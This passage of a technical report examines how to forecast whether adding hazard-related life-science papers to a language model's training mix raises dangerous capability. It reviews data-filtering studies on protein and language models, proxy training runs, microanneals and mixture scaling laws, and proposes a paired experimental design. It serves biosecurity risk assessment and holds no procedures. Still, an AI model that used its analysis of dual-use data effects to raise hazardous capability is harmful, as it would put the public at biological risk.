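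The protein models show a similar pattern. At 650 million parameters, removing the proteins of human-infecting virus families, 0.11% of all sequences, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 0.161, about 1.6 times as much. The 0.11% happened to include the retroviruses, which mattered far more than any other family, so the result may reflect the unequal value of different sequences more than steeply diminishing returns from removing more of them.

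### The effect is uneven within a hazard domain

Retroviruses accounted for most of the rise in loss in the largest protein model, but the viruses that contributed little matter even more for a safety forecast. Maiwald and colleagues sorted their test proteins into groups, including one for pathogens on official biosecurity control lists and one for influenza A. At 650 million parameters, the listed pathogens contributed 5.3% of the total rise in loss and influenza A contributed 0.3%, while proteins from other human-infecting virus families contributed 81.6%. A developer who saw only the average rise would have a poor idea of how the model's performance on the most worrying viruses had changed.

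Results on the mutation tests also varied across virus families. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers could be confident of a decline only for retroviruses. The family that includes dengue and Zika showed a large average drop of 0.294, but that average came from three laboratory datasets, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.614 to a gain of 0.025.

Maiwald's group found a partial explanation. Across viral families, the loss tended to rise most where the unfiltered model had predicted the proteins best, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 at the two largest sizes. Retroviruses were the best-predicted family. Removing data therefore tended to hurt most where the model had learned most from it, but this pattern is hard to use in advance because finding it requires training a model on the data.

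When a filter removed some viral families, the models also lost little performance on the families that remained. If language models behave the same way, adding papers on one group of viruses could raise scores mainly on questions about that group. For example, if 100 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions concerned those viruses and the model's accuracy on them rose by ten points, its overall biology score would rise by 0.8 points, which is too little to detect with a single pair of models.

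Filtering can also affect knowledge and behaviour differently. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, where the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents and can be removed with them, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with a harmful request. This is speculation, but it is a good reason not to assume that WMDP results apply to tests of behaviour.

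### Putting removed data back

All three groups further trained their filtered models on the kind of material they had removed, to see how long the effect of filtering would last. These experiments are the closest the filtering studies come to testing what happens when hazardous data is added.

O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on 24,453 papers on hazard-related biology, going through the collection twice for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that up to 305 million tokens are needed to restore the lost performance. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, so raising those scores required relevant text.

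Further training on about 1.3 billion tokens of the withheld viral proteins, 0.4% of the pretraining amount, restored the protein models' average performance on viral sequences and mutations to the level of the unfiltered models at every size. For the largest model, the computing cost less than $80.

The two experiments put back very different shares of what the filters had taken out, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Maiwald's group returned all 434,907 viral sequences. O'Brien's group removed more than 40 million documents with the strong filter and then trained on about 24,000 papers, whose 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the original training. Their result shows that a small, concentrated collection restores knowledge slowly, but not what would happen if most of the missing text were put back.

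The evidence also seems to conflict on whether larger models recover faster. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share increased with model size, because although their larger models learned more from each step, they also had more to regain. The conflict may come from the training budgets, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining tokens, while Maiwald's group gave every model the same number. If the amount of text needed for recovery grows with model size, but more slowly than model size, the share would fall in Rathi and Radford's setup and rise in Maiwald's.

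### Why an addition is not a removal in reverse

Removing hazardous text from the start measures everything that the text contributed. An addition to an existing mixture measures only what more text contributes to a model that has already learned from similar material. Let $S(H)$ be the score of a model trained on an amount $H$ of hazardous text, $H_0$ the amount in the existing mixture and $h$ the amount in the planned addition. Then

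$$\text{effect of removal} = S(H_0) - S(0)$$

$$\text{effect of addition} = S(H_0 + h) - S(H_0)$$

If capability rose linearly with the amount of hazardous text, the two effects would be proportional to the amounts of text. If the curve flattens, the addition has less effect. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of the hazardous text adds two points. A model already trained on a billion tokens of it would gain less than 0.1 points from another 20 million, while a model trained on only 20 million would gain the full two points. The developer therefore needs to know how much hazardous text the existing mixture contains. Measuring that means running a classifier over trillions of tokens, and classifiers make errors on rare material.

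Timing can have the opposite effect. The formula treats a token as equally useful whenever the model reads it, but a planned addition in midtraining comes late and in concentrated form. In the protein experiments, after the extra training on viral sequences, the filtered 650-million-parameter model was 1.9 percentage points better at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other than the unfiltered model, which had seen viral proteins throughout pretraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the filtered model had extra training and became slightly worse at predicting other proteins. Still, it means that a removal experiment does not set an upper limit on the effect of a late addition.

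Adding data on a harmless subject clearly can improve capability in it. Liu and colleagues tested a midtraining mix with 20% code, which lowered the loss on Python considerably. Clean comparisons are missing for hazardous data. Maiwald and colleagues describe one attempt by Black and colleagues (2025), *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, which used Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. Further training on such genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

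Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continued the pretraining of existing language models on hazard-related papers for a different purpose, to make models that keep their knowledge but refuse to reveal it. They used 5,000 papers from the same collection as O'Brien's group, at most about 10 million tokens, together with 10,000 Wikipedia documents. They marked the more hazardous sentences with a special token, then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse them when it was absent.

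With the token present, the models almost never refuse, so the WMDP biology score gives some idea of what they knew after training on the papers. The score rose from 79.2% to 80.4% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and from 69.8% to 70.7% for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and fell from 75.8% to 72.9% for Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion). The margin of error on these differences is a little over three points, so none of the three changes is clearly real.

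A flattening curve would predict this for models that already know most of the answers, and the amount of text is of the same order as the 20 million tokens from hazardous papers in the running example. But the experiment is weak evidence. The fine-tuning included 2,000 hazardous questions with answers and several thousand other exercises, and it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy even on non-science subjects, from 79.4% to 89.1%. An effect that large could easily hide a small gain or loss from the papers. The comparison models don't isolate the papers' effect, because their training included refusals or the deliberate removal of knowledge, both of which lower the WMDP score for other reasons. Lee and colleagues report no score for a model that had only the continued pretraining.

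The most useful missing comparison is between O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline and a model with unfiltered pretraining but filtered annealing. They combined two pretraining filters with two annealing filters, but paired unfiltered pretraining only with unfiltered annealing. The two models would differ only in the hazardous text that arrives late, so comparing them would show roughly what a developer with a planned addition wants to know. Academic papers made up 11.5 billion tokens, or 23%, of their annealing mix, so the dose would be well above the 4% in the running example and its effect easier to detect. The experiment would take fairly little compute because they have already released the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining. At their training speed, the remaining 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours.

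## Can small or short training runs stand in for the planned run?

A proxy run is useful only if the full-size model would respond similarly to the added data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes three shortcuts. Researchers can use a smaller model, for example one with 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion. They can change the treatment, for example by fine-tuning on mathematics instead of pretraining on it. Or they can measure something easier, such as loss on held-out text instead of task performance. Most proxy runs use at least two of these shortcuts, and each can mislead on its own.

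### Training a small model from scratch

In the oldest design, the developer trains a small model twice from random parameters, once on the existing mixture and once with the new data added, and keeps everything else the same. Small models are usually trained on proportionally fewer tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs only about a hundredth of the compute, and the developer can try many mixtures. To set its pretraining mixture, *Olmo 3* trained 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, about five models for every source of data.

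Such models can be small. *Olmix* (2026) compared how proxies and 1-billion-parameter models ranked the same mixtures. Proxies with more than 15 million parameters gave much the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. For proxies with 1 million parameters, the rank correlation fell to 0.73, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

This design fits a planned midtraining addition poorly. In the running example, the planned run adds the life-science papers to a model already trained on a lot of biology. A small model trained from scratch starts with no prior knowledge, and the papers make up a constant share of its data throughout training.

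### Continuing from an existing checkpoint

The developer can instead start from its own checkpoint and run a short annealing phase with and without the papers. This keeps the model's size and prior knowledge and shortens only the training on the papers. In an early version, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30% from the dataset under test and 70% from the default mix. Meta found this more efficient than fitting scaling laws for every small dataset.

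The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds the OLMo models, made the runs much shorter and called them microanneals. As *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, Ai2 mixed a candidate dataset with about the same amount of general web text, then trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture while the learning rate fell linearly to zero. Ai2 ran 19 microanneals on a total of 130 billion tokens, less than three full midtraining runs would have used. The table gives some of the scores on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

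| Text under test | Share of run | Tokens in run | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | – | 28.5 |
| Mathematics collection | 35% | 0.58 billion | 63.5 |
| Same collection, more web text | 12% | 1.72 billion | 61.0 |
| Two copies of the collection | 51% | 0.80 billion | 66.0 |
| Four copies of the collection | 51% | 1.57 billion | 65.0 |
| Synthetic problems with answers as code | 52% | 3.17 billion | 25.0 |
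| Similar problems rewritten in ordinary language | 48% | 6.40 billion | 65.5 |

With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two of the higher scores is about nine points. Ai2 concluded that some duplication helps, but the scores for one, two and four copies are too close to show it. The effects of the collection and of its form are clear. Problems with answers in code did not raise the score, while the rewritten version more than doubled it, a difference that a developer who knew only the subject of the data would have missed.

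Diluting the collection from 35% to 12% of the run made no clear difference either, although the number of mathematics tokens stayed at about 200 million. This is mildly encouraging for the running example because it suggests that a short run with a high share of papers can provide some evidence about a longer run with a low share. But the collection included the benchmark's training questions, and life-science papers are much less like exam questions.

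These early microanneals had a weak baseline. Ai2 compared each result with the starting checkpoint, but lowering the learning rate improves a model even when the data stays the same. In the same report, training on 50 billion tokens of the unchanged pretraining mix raised the average score on a multiple-choice suite from 69.6% to 74.0%, and on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, from 59.8% to 61.8%. Without a control run, a developer would credit those gains to the new papers. The web-only control in *Olmo 3* removes this error, although the team still measured some gains against the starting checkpoint.

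The length of the run also matters. *Olmo 3* reports that 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 5.0 points, and 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5. The gain grew roughly in proportion to the tokens, whereas extra copies of the mathematics collection added little or nothing. So there is no standard factor for converting a short run's result into a long run's. Ai2 screened datasets with microanneals, including 80 on 25 mathematics sources. It then tested the promising datasets together in full 100-billion-token runs and briefly instruction-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains survived.

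### How often does a small model pick the right corpus?

The best evidence on small models trained from scratch comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on 100 billion tokens. Some of the corpora are separate web collections, and others are variants of one collection, such as a version with a stricter filter or without code. The experiments took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

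The researchers then asked whether a small model could tell which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. They call the share of correct answers decision accuracy:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all pairs of corpora, $y_A$ is the average score of the three large models for corpus $A$, and $\hat y_A$ is the score the small model predicts. The bracket equals 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

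Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly identified which of two data mixtures would do better in a large run for about 80% of pairs (about 240 of 300), averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large run. Partly trained models predicted the better mixture as well as smaller, fully trained models that used the same compute.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried to extrapolate. For each corpus, they fitted one curve from compute $C$ to loss $L$ and another from loss to accuracy, using models of several sizes:

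$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

All the other letters are fitted constants. None of the eight variants of this method led to better decisions than ranking models of one size with the same compute. This is disappointing because only extrapolation can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, and the observed trends often cross. Presumably the fits add about as much error as they remove.

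The 80% average hides large differences between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models were enough to predict the better corpus well with 100,000 times less compute than the target. HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a passage, needed far more compute. SocialIQA, on everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was predictable only from partly trained versions of the target models. Benchmarks tend to be predictable when scores vary little between random seeds or differ widely between corpora. Even at the largest size, the standard deviation between runs with different seeds reached two percentage points for some corpora on most tasks.

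Some tests became predictable when the researchers measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct answer instead of their accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a model's preferred answer changes, but the probability of the correct answer can rise long before that. On two programming tests, predictions based on the small models' accuracy were little better than chance, while those based on probability were right about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, predictions stayed near chance with either measure and rose above 80% only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability. For mathematics, the small models' results could therefore be used to predict which corpus would make correct answers more probable, but not which would produce more correct answers, which is what a safety forecast usually concerns.

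### The learning rate can reverse the answer

All of these comparisons used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in those settings can reverse which corpus looks better. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a filtered web corpus and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. At one learning rate, the original corpus gave the lower loss and the higher benchmark scores. A slightly higher rate, which practitioners might just as reasonably have chosen, reversed both results.

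A single training step is enough to see how this can happen. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the training text and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on held-out text. The step changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell$, and a Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in held-out loss:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell$$

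The first term is large when the change that helps the model predict the training text also helps it predict the held-out text. The second term, in which $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss, measures how much of the gain a step loses by overshooting. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can outweigh the first.

Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature term of 10, and dataset B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0078. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so the ranking reverses.

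Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a tiny learning rate, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets with target models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning each target model's settings to its dataset. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard rates. At tiny rates it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy they tried, and above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target. They also proved that, for a simplified class of networks, a small enough learning rate preserves the ranking of datasets if the network is wide enough.

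They argue that a data experiment should aim to predict each dataset's best result after tuning, and criticise Magnusson and colleagues for keeping the settings fixed. A hazard forecast has a different aim, because a mixture's uplift is the difference between two models trained under the same settings, and few developers would retune a run because 4% of the data had changed. A short run from the developer's own checkpoint should therefore start at the learning rate of the planned phase. A tiny rate could still help rank candidate datasets by how strongly they push a model towards hazardous knowledge, but a model trained that way learns so little that the method gives no direct estimate of the uplift in points.

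### Measuring skills that small models do not have

Small models can't do most of what dangerous-capability evaluations test. This causes a floor effect, where the model scores at chance with or without the new data, so the comparison is uninformative. On WMDP, a small proxy could score 25% both times even if the papers would add five points to the full-size model's score. On Cybench, it would probably solve no puzzles either time.

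*Olmo 3* deals with the floor by scoring models of less than about 1 billion parameters on how well they predict the text of correct answers, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{number of bytes in the answer}}$$

If a model gives a correct ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, it scores 1.0 bits per byte. If new data doubles that probability to 1 in 512, the score improves to 0.9, although the model may still give a wrong answer a higher probability.

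For harder skills, the final answer contains too little information. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, plotted the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics during training. It was very noisy and tended to fall, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved. Their method, rBridge, has a leading model write out its reasoning and measures how well the small model predicts each token of it:

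$$\text{score}_i=-\log p_{\text{small}}(\text{token}_i)\times w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is higher when the leading model was more confident in that token, so steps that matter to the solution count more than incidental wording and layout.

On the 25 corpora from *DataDecide*, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxies of under 100 million parameters, and needed at least 100 times less compute than the best earlier measure to reach that accuracy. But that test covered two fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks. For harder skills, Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion at different points in training on the same data. The small model's score predicted the large model's accuracy on six benchmarks with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. This shows that the small model's score and the large model's accuracy improve together as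 training continues. Their only evidence on whether the two would also move together if the data changed is a single second dataset, on which a curve fitted to the first also gave low errors.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also score a model's token predictions on an expert's solution, but without needing the expert's confidence. They combine ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. The best of the 80 measures ranked more than 85% of the pairs from *DataDecide* correctly with about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. That accuracy is probably somewhat inflated, because the best measure was picked after seeing the results. No single measure was best for every use. rBridge did poorly when Patel and colleagues used it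 to rank 18 finished models on hard reasoning tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.33.

In principle, this approach suits dangerous capabilities well, because a model that can't solve a single Cybench puzzle might still predict an expert's written solution better after training on security data. But so far Patel and colleagues have tested the choice of pretraining data only on multiple-choice benchmarks, and they haven't tried the method on agentic tasks. For biology, the expert solutions would be detailed hazardous procedures, which someone would have to write and keep secure.

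### Mathematics and code

Mathematics and code, like dangerous skills, require several correct steps, so how proxies do on them gives some idea of how they might do on dangerous skills. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, argue that very small proxies often fail to generalise to such tasks. Their own experiment tested somewhat larger proxies. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens each, and checked how well much shorter runs reproduced the resulting ranking of mixtures. The table gives the rank correlations, with the last column covering only the 24 best mixtures.

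| Tokens per short run | General | Code | Mathematics | Mathematics, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Mathematics was the easiest of the three to rank overall, probably because the mixtures contained very different amounts of it, so the scores were far apart, whereas scores on the general benchmarks barely differed. The shortest runs were useless for ranking the best mixtures. Short runs also badly underestimated the full runs' mathematics scores, reaching only 57% of them at 2 billion tokens and 74% at 12 billion. Even a short run can distinguish a mixture with a lot of mathematics from one with little, but a 4% addition is a much smaller difference.

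A longer search with a small proxy doesn't reliably find a better mixture for a large model. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, used a 70-million-parameter model to search for a good mixture and then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the result. As the search went on, the small model's results on the selected mixtures kept improving, but the large model's results went up and down. The order in which skills held the small model back transferred better. Concentrating the large model's training on its weakest skills in that order brought all of them to the target level with about 31% fewer tokens on average than an even split. A small model may therefore predict which skills come first more reliably than how much a given mixture will teach.

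### From ranking corpora to forecasting one addition

Most of these experiments test something easier than hazard forecasting. Decision accuracy counts only whether a proxy picks the better corpus. In the running example, the likely direction of the effect is already clear, and a proxy could predict that direction correctly every time without giving a useful estimate of the effect's size.

The differences are also smaller. Many of the pairs in *DataDecide* are entirely different corpora, while the developer's two mixtures share 96% of their text. Suppose that the true uplift is $\delta$ points, that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the developer trains $n$ models on each mixture. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability that the comparison even gets the sign right is

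$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a one-point uplift and a standard deviation of two points, this is 64% with one model per mixture and 73% with three. Reaching 95% would take 22 models per mixture. Two points was the high end in *DataDecide*, but a one-point uplift from a 4% addition is quite plausible.

Using a smaller model biases the estimate in a way that more seeds can't correct. The effect of filtering grew with model size in both protein and language models, so a small proxy may underestimate the uplift. A small proxy can also overestimate it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives MMLU scores before and after midtraining for four sizes of model. The smallest, a 1-billion-parameter model, rose from near chance (26.9%) to 44.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.9 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained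 2.0. The midtraining data included many questions with answers, which probably taught the smallest model to handle multiple-choice exams, something the larger models could already do.

Meta reports a more extreme case of the same effect in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Annealing on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but had a negligible effect on the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could already solve such problems without the extra training.

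A small model may also have learned nothing that any measure could detect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many facts the models memorised. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. With the share fixed, memorisation jumped to most of the facts once models passed a critical size.

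Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity. In a small model, general patterns of language do this better than facts about people who appear in a small part of the text. A larger model has capacity left after storing the most useful patterns, so it can learn the facts too. The critical share follows a power law in model size, which makes it predictable in principle. The jump also appears in the loss, so measuring likelihood instead of accuracy doesn't necessarily reveal an effect earlier.

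Invented biographies are an extreme case because nothing else in the training data helps a model predict them, whereas life-science papers share vocabulary and facts with a lot of ordinary text. However, Gu and colleagues found the same relationship between critical share and model size for real facts from Wikipedia, and similar thresholds for a simple mathematical task. They conclude that a small model's performance on a small domain may give "little to no predictive signal" about larger models. This is the most worrying result here for a hazard forecast, because if a small proxy shows no uplift, the data may be harmless or the model may have been too small to learn from it.

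*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* draws the general conclusion that proxy runs alone can't establish whether results carry over to a larger scale. To check, a developer needs at least some runs close to the full model's size, but doesn't have to train the full model both ways.

### A paired design for the running example

Suppose the planned model has 32 billion parameters and the developer also has a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data. This is realistic, since Ai2 developed the recipe in *Olmo 3* on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to a 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the proxy runs can start from the smaller model's checkpoint from just before midtraining. Each run lasts 5 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned phase. The learning rate starts at the planned value and falls along the planned curve, compressed to fit the shorter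 run. The runs use four mixtures.

| Mixture | Existing sources | Life-science papers | Tokens of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100% | None | 0 |
| Planned share | 96% | 4%, a random sample | 0.2 billion |
| Full amount | 60% | 40%, all of them | 2 billion |
| Full amount, screened | 60% | 40%, flagged papers replaced by unflagged ones | 2 billion |

The planned-share mixture has the planned concentration of papers but only a tenth of the total number. The full-amount mixture has all the papers, at ten times the planned concentration. Neither reproduces the planned run, but a large uplift becomes much less likely if both show little change. The screened mixture separates the effect of the flagged papers from that of biology in general. It needs extra harmless papers, which should match the originals in length and style.

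The developer trains three models on each mixture with different data orders. The first model on every mixture uses the same order for the text that the mixtures share, and so do the second and third. Comparing models with matching orders may cancel some of the random variation. If $p_r^{+}$ and $p_r^{-}$ are the probabilities that the $r$-th pair of models, with and without the papers, give to the correct answer $a_q$ of question $q$, the average gain is

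$$\hat d=\frac{1}{RQ}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big[\log_2 p_r^{+}(a_q)-\log_2 p_r^{-}(a_q)\big]$$

with $R=3$ pairs and $Q=1{,}273$ biology questions. The developer should record the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. In *DataDecide*, the total probability of all the options was often as good a predictor as that of the correct one, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect exposure to the subject. A model that has read more virology may find all four options less surprising without knowing which is right. If the correct answer gains no more than the others, the papers have taught vocabulary but not necessarily facts. WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions can serve as a check that the scores aren't rising for some unrelated reason.

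Accuracy is still worth recording, but three pairs are too few to measure it precisely. If the difference in accuracy varies between pairs with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±2.5 points.

At the training speeds reported in *Olmo 3*, the twelve runs on the 7-billion-parameter model take about 2,200 GPU-hours. The developer then repeats the control and the full-amount mixture once each from the 32-billion-parameter checkpoint, which takes another 1,400. The total, 3,600 GPU-hours, is about a quarter of what a single pair of complete midtraining runs would take at the larger size. One pair at 32 billion parameters can't give a precise estimate, but it can reveal an effect that didn't show up in the smaller model or looked much larger there.

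Merging models could extend the design to other shares without further training. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of one model on different datasets, then took weighted averages of the copies' parameters to imitate models trained on mixtures. Ranking mixtures by these averages worked about as well as ranking them by proxy models trained directly on the mixtures, which used six times as many tokens in total. The developer could average the parameters of a control model and the matching full-amount model, weighted 90% and 10%, to imitate a 4% share of papers, and check the imitation against the runs at the planned share.

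The developer can convert a gain in probability into points of accuracy by evaluating a series of older checkpoints and fitting a curve that relates the two. That curve would reflect ordinary training, and a batch of life-science papers might change the relationship. Finally, the developer gives the 32-billion-parameter pair a short round of instruction tuning, because a gain in the base model may not persist after post-training.

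## Can mixture scaling laws forecast a hazardous skill?

A pair of training runs measures the effect of a planned addition at one share of the mixture. A mixture scaling law can predict the effect at shares and model sizes the developer has not tried. Such laws often predict the loss on ordinary text to within one or two percent. They are much less suited to a small new source of hazardous text, because its share lies at the edge of the range the fitting runs cover and a test score depends on more than the loss.

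### From one source to a mixture

The standard scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has no place for the mixture. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. A developer trains small models of several sizes, fits the five constants to their losses, and puts in the planned $N$ and $D$.

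Training on a different mixture changes the constants in this formula. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that, for any fixed mixture, the loss on a held-out text still follows the formula, even if the text comes from none of the training sources. In principle, that text could be a collection of virology papers. A mixture scaling law adds a rule for how the constants depend on each source's share of the mixture.

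### An exponential law

The simplest case keeps the model size and the number of tokens fixed. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained small models on five mixtures of code and web pages. They subtracted a constant from the loss on each kind of text and found that the logarithm of the remainder changed in a straight line with that text's share. For $M$ sources, their law is

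$$L_i=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M}t_{ij}\,r_j\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on held-out text $i$ and $r_j$ is the share of source $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The constant $t_{ij}$ measures how source $j$ affects text $i$, with lower values meaning that the source helps more. Because the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ only rescales $k_i$, so only the differences between sources matter.

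To test the law, Ye's group trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, with shares in steps of 12.5%. They fitted the law's constants to 24 of the mixtures and predicted the losses for the other eight. The table compares the average error of these predictions with the average error from always guessing the middle of the observed range.

| Held-out text | Error of the law | Error of the guess |
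|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.037 | 0.876 |
| Books | 0.007 | 0.133 |
| Web pages | 0.008 | 0.105 |

The group considered a power law in the share but rejected it because it gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, while real models learn something about a kind of text from other sources.

Such a fit holds for one model size and one length of training. To predict the loss of a larger model, Ye and colleagues extrapolate the loss of each small run to more training steps, then to a larger size, and fit the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. They used this method to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the model matched the standard mixture's final performance in 73% of the steps. To fit the law, they trained a 70-million-parameter model on each of 40 mixtures and three larger sizes on 20 of them, with 30 billion tokens per run. Measured as parameters times tokens, these runs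 took about six times the compute of the final run. The method therefore saves compute only if the planned model is much larger or the developer uses the same fit for many decisions.

### Model size and tokens in the same formula

Shukor and colleagues put everything into one formula. Their additive law is

$$L=E+\frac{1}{\sum_j C_j r_j^{\gamma_j}}+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with two constants, $C_j$ and $\gamma_j$, for each source. In their joint law, $A$ and $B$ also depend on the shares:

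$$A(r)=\Big(\sum_j C^{A}_j r_j\Big)^{\gamma_A}\qquad B(r)=\Big(\sum_j C^{B}_j r_j\Big)^{\gamma_B}$$

They fitted both laws to models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters trained on seven sources, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For C4, a large collection of web pages, the average error was about 0.3% with either law. For Wikipedia it was 4.5% with the additive law and 2.1% with the joint one, but for code the joint law was worse, at 2.5% against 1.2% for the additive law. About 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit.

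In the additive law, a change in mixture has the same effect at every model size. This conflicts with the filtering experiments, in which removing a subject from the data raised the loss on that subject more in larger models. In the joint law, the effect can grow with model size, but only if the size-dependent term partly cancels the constant term in small models. A developer who fits the additive law to small runs would probably underestimate the papers' effect on a large model.

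The law does work for texts outside the training sources. Shukor's group fitted it to the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset for turning models into assistants, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 25% for a model trained on the sources' standard proportions.

### Sources compete for capacity

Two papers from 2026 try to derive a law from how models learn. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, treat a text source as a long list of skills, a few very common and most of them rare. Sources share the common skills, such as grammar, and differ in the rare ones. The rare skills compete for the model's limited capacity, as the facts did in Gu and colleagues' experiments, so raising one source's share takes capacity from the others. Their formula for the loss on source $i$ is

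$$L_i=E_i+\frac{c_i}{x_i^{\,b_i}}+\frac{A_i}{(D\,r_i)^{a_i}}$$

where $x_i$ is the capacity that the model devotes to that source. The last term is noise from having seen too few examples.

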